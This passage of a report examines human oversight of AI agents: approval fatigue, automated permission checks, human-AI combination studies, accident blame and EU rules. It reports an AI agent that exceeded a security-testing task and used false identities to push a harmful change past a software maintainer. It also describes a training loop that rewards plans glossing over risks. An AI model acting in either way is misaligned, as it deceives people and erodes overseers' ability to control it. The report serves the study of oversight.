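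| Display the agent's work more clearly | Tested on small groups: faster, hardly more accurate |
| Run automated checks first | Tested: caught far more dangerous commands than people did |
| Plant errors and act on the results | Tested as a measure of attention, argued for as a way to improve it |
| Teach people what errors to expect | Partly tested, through warnings about AI errors |
| Enforce breaks, rotate staff and practise without AI | Argued for, from research on attention and skill loss |
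| Review related actions in batches | Argued for |
| Track how long reviews take and how often people refuse | Argued for |
| Choose and reward reviewers differently | Argued for |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake | New idea, argued for |
| Track whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire | New idea, argued for |

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. Adding a warning takes little effort, but people may forget it after weeks of working with an agent that is nearly always right.

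### Careless approvals as training data

Poor oversight could also make later AI models harder to oversee. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so models learn to produce more of what people rate highly or accept. Mitchell and colleagues describe a tired user who approves a plan after skimming it, and a developer who records the approval as a success. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which encourage the next user to skim too. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval rather than work that someone has checked.

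If enough reviewers are tired, training a model to win their approval can teach it to leave out risks. Suppose, as an invented example, that careful reviewers approve 90% of plans that state their risks openly and 60% of plans that gloss over them. Tired reviewers approve 80% of the open plans, because a stated risk makes some reviewers stop, and 95% of the plans that gloss over risks. Open plans get more approvals when all reviewers are careful, but plans that gloss over risks get more once over two thirds of reviewers are tired.

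Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop and do not show that it has happened to a particular product. The first step is plausible, since most testers in Anthropic's trial approved a clearly dangerous command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The later steps depend on how developers use the data. Developers would weaken the loop if they ignored permission prompts in training, or gave an approval less weight when the same reviewer had just missed a planted error. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how good the oversight was.

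### Three objections to the design programme

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while it carries out a long plan. They also cite users' reports of fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with an AI model. That study is little evidence of whether someone can supervise an agent. The difference between evaluating results and authorising actions is a better argument, but it shows only that adapting to agents would be harder than adapting to search engines.

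Others expect better tools and explanations to be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can mislead, and that no display can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who does not know the subject. Results from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support the claim that explanations can mislead.

The most far-reaching objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that training on people's preferences cannot replace oversight if those preferences come from people who are not checking. This is a good reply to anyone who measures success by user approval, but it is weaker against training methods that use other evidence, such as whether a program works.

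### Trials over weeks of real work

Most of the experiments lasted an hour or less, but the dispute is largely about what happens once the novelty wears off. A better trial would randomly assign people to different remedies in their ordinary jobs for at least six weeks. The system would plant harmless errors, and the researchers would record how many of these people caught, how many correct outputs they rejected and how much time they spent, including setup, breaks and handovers. Because Mitchell and colleagues doubt that any single remedy is enough, one group should get several at once.

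Such a trial need not be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 15% to 30%, researchers would need about 120 planted errors in each group. Twenty reviewers in each group, each given one planted error a week for six weeks, would supply that many. In practice the trial would need more reviewers, because one person's results tend to resemble each other.

If a remedy still raised the catch rate in the sixth week, with no more false alarms and at a cost employers would accept, that would support Norman as well as Mitchell and colleagues. A gain that disappeared by then would suggest it came only from the remedy's novelty. If people caught more errors but also rejected more sound work, researchers would have to check whether those people had become better at recognising errors or only more suspicious.

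## Disputed: should human input be kept, moved or removed?

Design can improve human input only so far, so an organisation also has to decide where people belong in the process. The reactor's owner could keep requiring the operator to approve every valve change, ask the operator to set the temperature limits and deal with unusual cases instead, or let the controller run alone. Each choice has serious defenders, who often have different kinds of decisions in mind.

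### The case for removing people

A person who approves a machine's decisions improves them only if they correct more errors than they introduce. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the outcomes measured, using only the better of the two would have given better results on average.

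The average hides large differences:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of person or AI alone |
|---|---|
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text | +0.19 (not significant) |

In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. They cite a study that used the same set-up for several tasks:

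| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they corrected 17 more than they spoiled. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the hotel reviews. People may therefore have had useful information about the reviews but been unable to tell when to rely on it.

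Most of the AI systems in those experiments classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This shortfall remains with generative AI, though it has not clearly grown, because the two analyses' confidence intervals overlap.

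The new analysis also weakens the most encouraging result from 2024. In the 2024 data, when people were better than the AI, human-AI combinations beat people alone, and therefore the better of the two, by 0.46 standard deviations. In the 2026 data, combinations beat people alone by a wide margin only when the AI was better than people.

The automated analysis may contain errors, since its creators checked only 30 papers at each stage. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall only to 0.20. A bigger limitation is that only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the rest provide no evidence on whether removing the person would have helped.

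Human intervention can also defeat a working safety system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the automation shut down the reactor and started backup pumps. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. Over a third of the core melted. A journalist who covered the accident later said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps on.

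### What removal requires

Before removing people, a designer has to know that the machine is better. Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better party from each experiment's own results, which makes removal look slightly better than it is, because the higher of two noisy scores is partly luck. If people and AI were equally good and each average came from 50 independent measurements, the higher average would overstate their true level by about 0.08 standard deviations. That is too little to explain a shortfall of 0.35, but a designer who has no such results for the task at hand may still not know whether the machine is better.

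The machine also has to keep outperforming people when conditions change. A reactor controller with no pump sensor could do better than its operators for years and still lose the batch on the day the pump stops. Its average performance on ordinary days would be little help in predicting that failure.

Results also varied widely between experiments. In the 2026 comparison with the better party, about 94% of the variation came from real differences rather than chance. The average is therefore a reason to test whether a person helps in a particular job, but it cannot replace that test. These experiments do not measure long-term effects, such as whether people keep their skills.

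### The case for moving people to goals, plans and exceptions

An organisation can remove people from one decision and ask for their input on another. People are usually a better source than the machine on what they want and which consequences they could not accept. Those who favour moving human input would therefore ask people about goals, plans and exceptions, and leave the individual steps to the machine.

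The two meta-analyses give some support to dividing the work between people and AI. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each in advance. In those experiments, people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, but the result was not significant. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work (p = 0.031). However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

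Data from real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts.

Users are well placed to judge a plan. A developer may not know whether a long command is safe, but will notice if the agent plans to rewrite code that another team owns. A user who rejects a plan has not necessarily found an error, since people also change their minds when they see their request spelled out. But even then, the user has given the agent new information. The 39% figure does not measure how many dangerous plans users approve. Approving a plan also offers no protection if the agent later departs from it.

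In August 2026, Anthropic made automated checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. If a check blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for permission. People therefore deal mainly with plans and exceptions. Anthropic initially kept the old default for enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change.

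Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off. For these users, the automated check replaced little or no review. The new mode also ignores their broadest rules, which would have let almost any command through.

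*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three companies use the automated checks. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The engineer had moved from approving steps to reviewing finished work. This avoids many interruptions but delays any correction until the morning.

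The same three companies keep human approval for actions that affect other people or could do serious damage. The Nuro engineer still checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. At Gusto, a business software company, an engineer verifies every action that affects production infrastructure, the systems its customers depend on. A manager at Garner Health does not let the automated check approve emails or messages to other people. Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for its own publicity, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the automated checks work.

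### Harm in real sessions

To supplement its trial with 1,053 testers, Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

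Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures do not establish that the automated check prevented the harm, because Anthropic did not assign sessions to the two groups at random. Some engineers switch to manual approval for their most dangerous work, as the engineer at Gusto does. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people reviewed actions as well as the automated check did.

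The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety system did not flag. Suppose, with invented numbers of sessions, that it flags automated sessions three times as often:

| | Manual approval | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

In this example, the automated check has the lower rate among flagged sessions but lets through more harm overall. The automated check could also be better than it appears in Anthropic's comparison, because an automated session may contain more actions and so more chances to do harm. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to assign the type of review at random and grade a sample of all sessions.

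### The case for keeping people in individual decisions

Some decisions call for more than accuracy. Ben Green (2021) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that judges, social workers and other officials who apply public policy to individuals have to treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to each person's circumstances. An algorithm applies its rules consistently but cannot adapt them to a case that nobody foresaw. A family that loses its benefits may reasonably want an official who can listen to its reasons and has the authority to change the decision.

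A person can also stop a machine that is pursuing the wrong aim. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent being tested on a security task in July 2026 went beyond that task and tried to get a harmful change into a public software project, using false identities to press for approval. The person who maintained the project refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

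The maintainer was in a better position than someone clicking through permission prompts because the change came from a stranger, the maintainer was responsible for the project, and the change could not go in without approval. The agent tried to persuade the maintainer but failed because the maintainer judged the change independently.

We can't tell from one refusal how often maintainers would catch such changes. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Automated monitoring also helped by detecting the unusual network traffic that led AISI to stop the tests. The incident is a good argument for using both human and automated checks, since the agent had to deceive a person to pass the human check but could not use persuasion to get past a traffic monitor.

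### What Article 14 requires

The current text of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system safely.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do great harm.

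For most other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and use, but does not require a person to approve every decision. It therefore appears to allow moving human input as well as keeping it, for example by having people set limits beforehand or step in only when something goes wrong.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

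Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A system that meets the official standards counts as complying with the parts of the law those standards cover. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

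A standard for oversight will be hard to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clearly defined when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but has to run a test to find out whether the operator would press it in time.

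### False security and misplaced blame

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that, according to most research, people cannot reliably provide the oversight these documents call for. The promise of oversight can also make a bad algorithm acceptable. An agency can answer critics of an inaccurate system by pointing to the caseworker who has the final say, and can blame the caseworker when the system harms someone.

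Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get approval through a public, democratic process. He argues that an agency should not use an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person in charge. His proposal moves the most important human judgement to the decision to adopt the system, but he does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

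Public approval also has weaknesses. The agency that wants the algorithm writes the justification, and reviewers may know less about the system than the agency does. Reviewers also cannot foresee every case, so someone still needs the power to correct individual decisions afterwards. But they can ask whether the algorithm should exist at all, which a caseworker has no authority to decide.

Elish is concerned about what happens to the operator after an accident. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

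Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main examples. The presidential commission on the accident wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". But the control room had no direct indicator of an important cooling-water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had ignored repeated problems with clogged filters and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. These were human failures too, but early news coverage focused on the operators.

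The accident can therefore support removing the operators, since the pumps would have kept running without their intervention. It can also support giving the operators better instruments, since they might have left the pumps on if they'd had a direct reading of the water level.

Elish also discusses the Tempe crash, after which the Uber operator faced possible criminal charges. The crumple zone idea fits this case less well, because the operator was watching a show and could have seen the pedestrian in time. But Uber had chosen to put one person alone in the car and to delay hard braking. An operator can be partly at fault and still be blamed for what others did.

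Accountability is a poor reason to keep a person who cannot change the outcome. Keeping them gives the public someone to blame, but leaves the people who designed, bought and staffed the system with less reason to fix it.

### Deciding where human input belongs

An organisation can estimate whether an approval step is worth keeping by comparing its average benefit and cost per decision. The step is worthwhile if:

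e × f × L > (1 − e) × s × C + D

e is the machine's error rate, f is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and L is the loss from an uncorrected error. s is the share of the machine's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes, C is the loss from each wrong change, and D is the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay.

Suppose the machine errs on 1% of decisions, an uncorrected error costs $10,000 and the person corrects 30% of the errors. The benefit is 0.01 × 0.3 × $10,000 = $30 per decision. If the person spoils 2% of the right decisions at $500 each, and each review costs $5, the total cost is 0.99 × 0.02 × $500 + $5 = $14.90. The approval step is worth keeping, but a change in any one of these figures could reverse that:

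| Change to the example | Benefit | Cost | Keep the approval step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $14.90 | Yes |
| Machine errs on only 0.1% of decisions | $3 | $14.99 | No |
| Person corrects only 10% of its errors | $10 | $14.90 | No |
| Errors are easy to undo and cost $1,000 | $3 | $14.90 | No |
| Each review costs $30 because of delay | $30 | $39.90 | No |

Relative accuracy matters because a person who is less accurate than the machine tends to spoil more decisions and correct fewer. But a reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to f, which depends on how far the person's errors overlap with the machine's. Suppose the machine misses 10% of faults. A skilled reviewer who reads the same thermometer as the machine finds 90% of all faults but only 20% of those the machine missed. A less skilled reviewer who calls the pump house finds 50% of all faults and 50% of those the machine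 missed. The skilled reviewer lets 8% of faults through, compared with 5% for the less skilled one. An organisation should therefore test candidates on cases the machine got wrong before choosing a reviewer.

An error does less harm if it can be reversed. If an AI agent works on a copy of a database, its user can let it act freely and review the result before replacing the original. An irreversible action, such as sending customers' data to a stranger, needs approval first. But high stakes do not justify an approval step if nobody is really checking. If an error costs $1 million and the machine makes one error per 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who corrects 30% of the errors saves an average of $300 per decision. One who corrects only 1% saves $10, which is less than the roughly $15 that the approval step costs in the example, counting both the review and the correct decisions that the reviewer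 changes to wrong ones.

If a person cannot give a useful answer in time, asking for one only adds delay. The input then has to come earlier, as when a driver sets the sensitivity of the emergency brakes before a journey, or the machine has to reach a safe state and wait. When there is plenty of time, an organisation can have a reviewer make separate enquiries rather than just read the machine's summary.

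The formula leaves out who must answer for the result. A court or a benefits office may need an official to take responsibility for each decision, even if the official rarely improves it. That official needs the time, information and authority to decide differently. The people who chose the system must also answer for their choices. If a reactor's owner saves money by leaving out the pump sensor and the operator approves a valve change that cannot work, the owner should have to explain why the sensor was missing.
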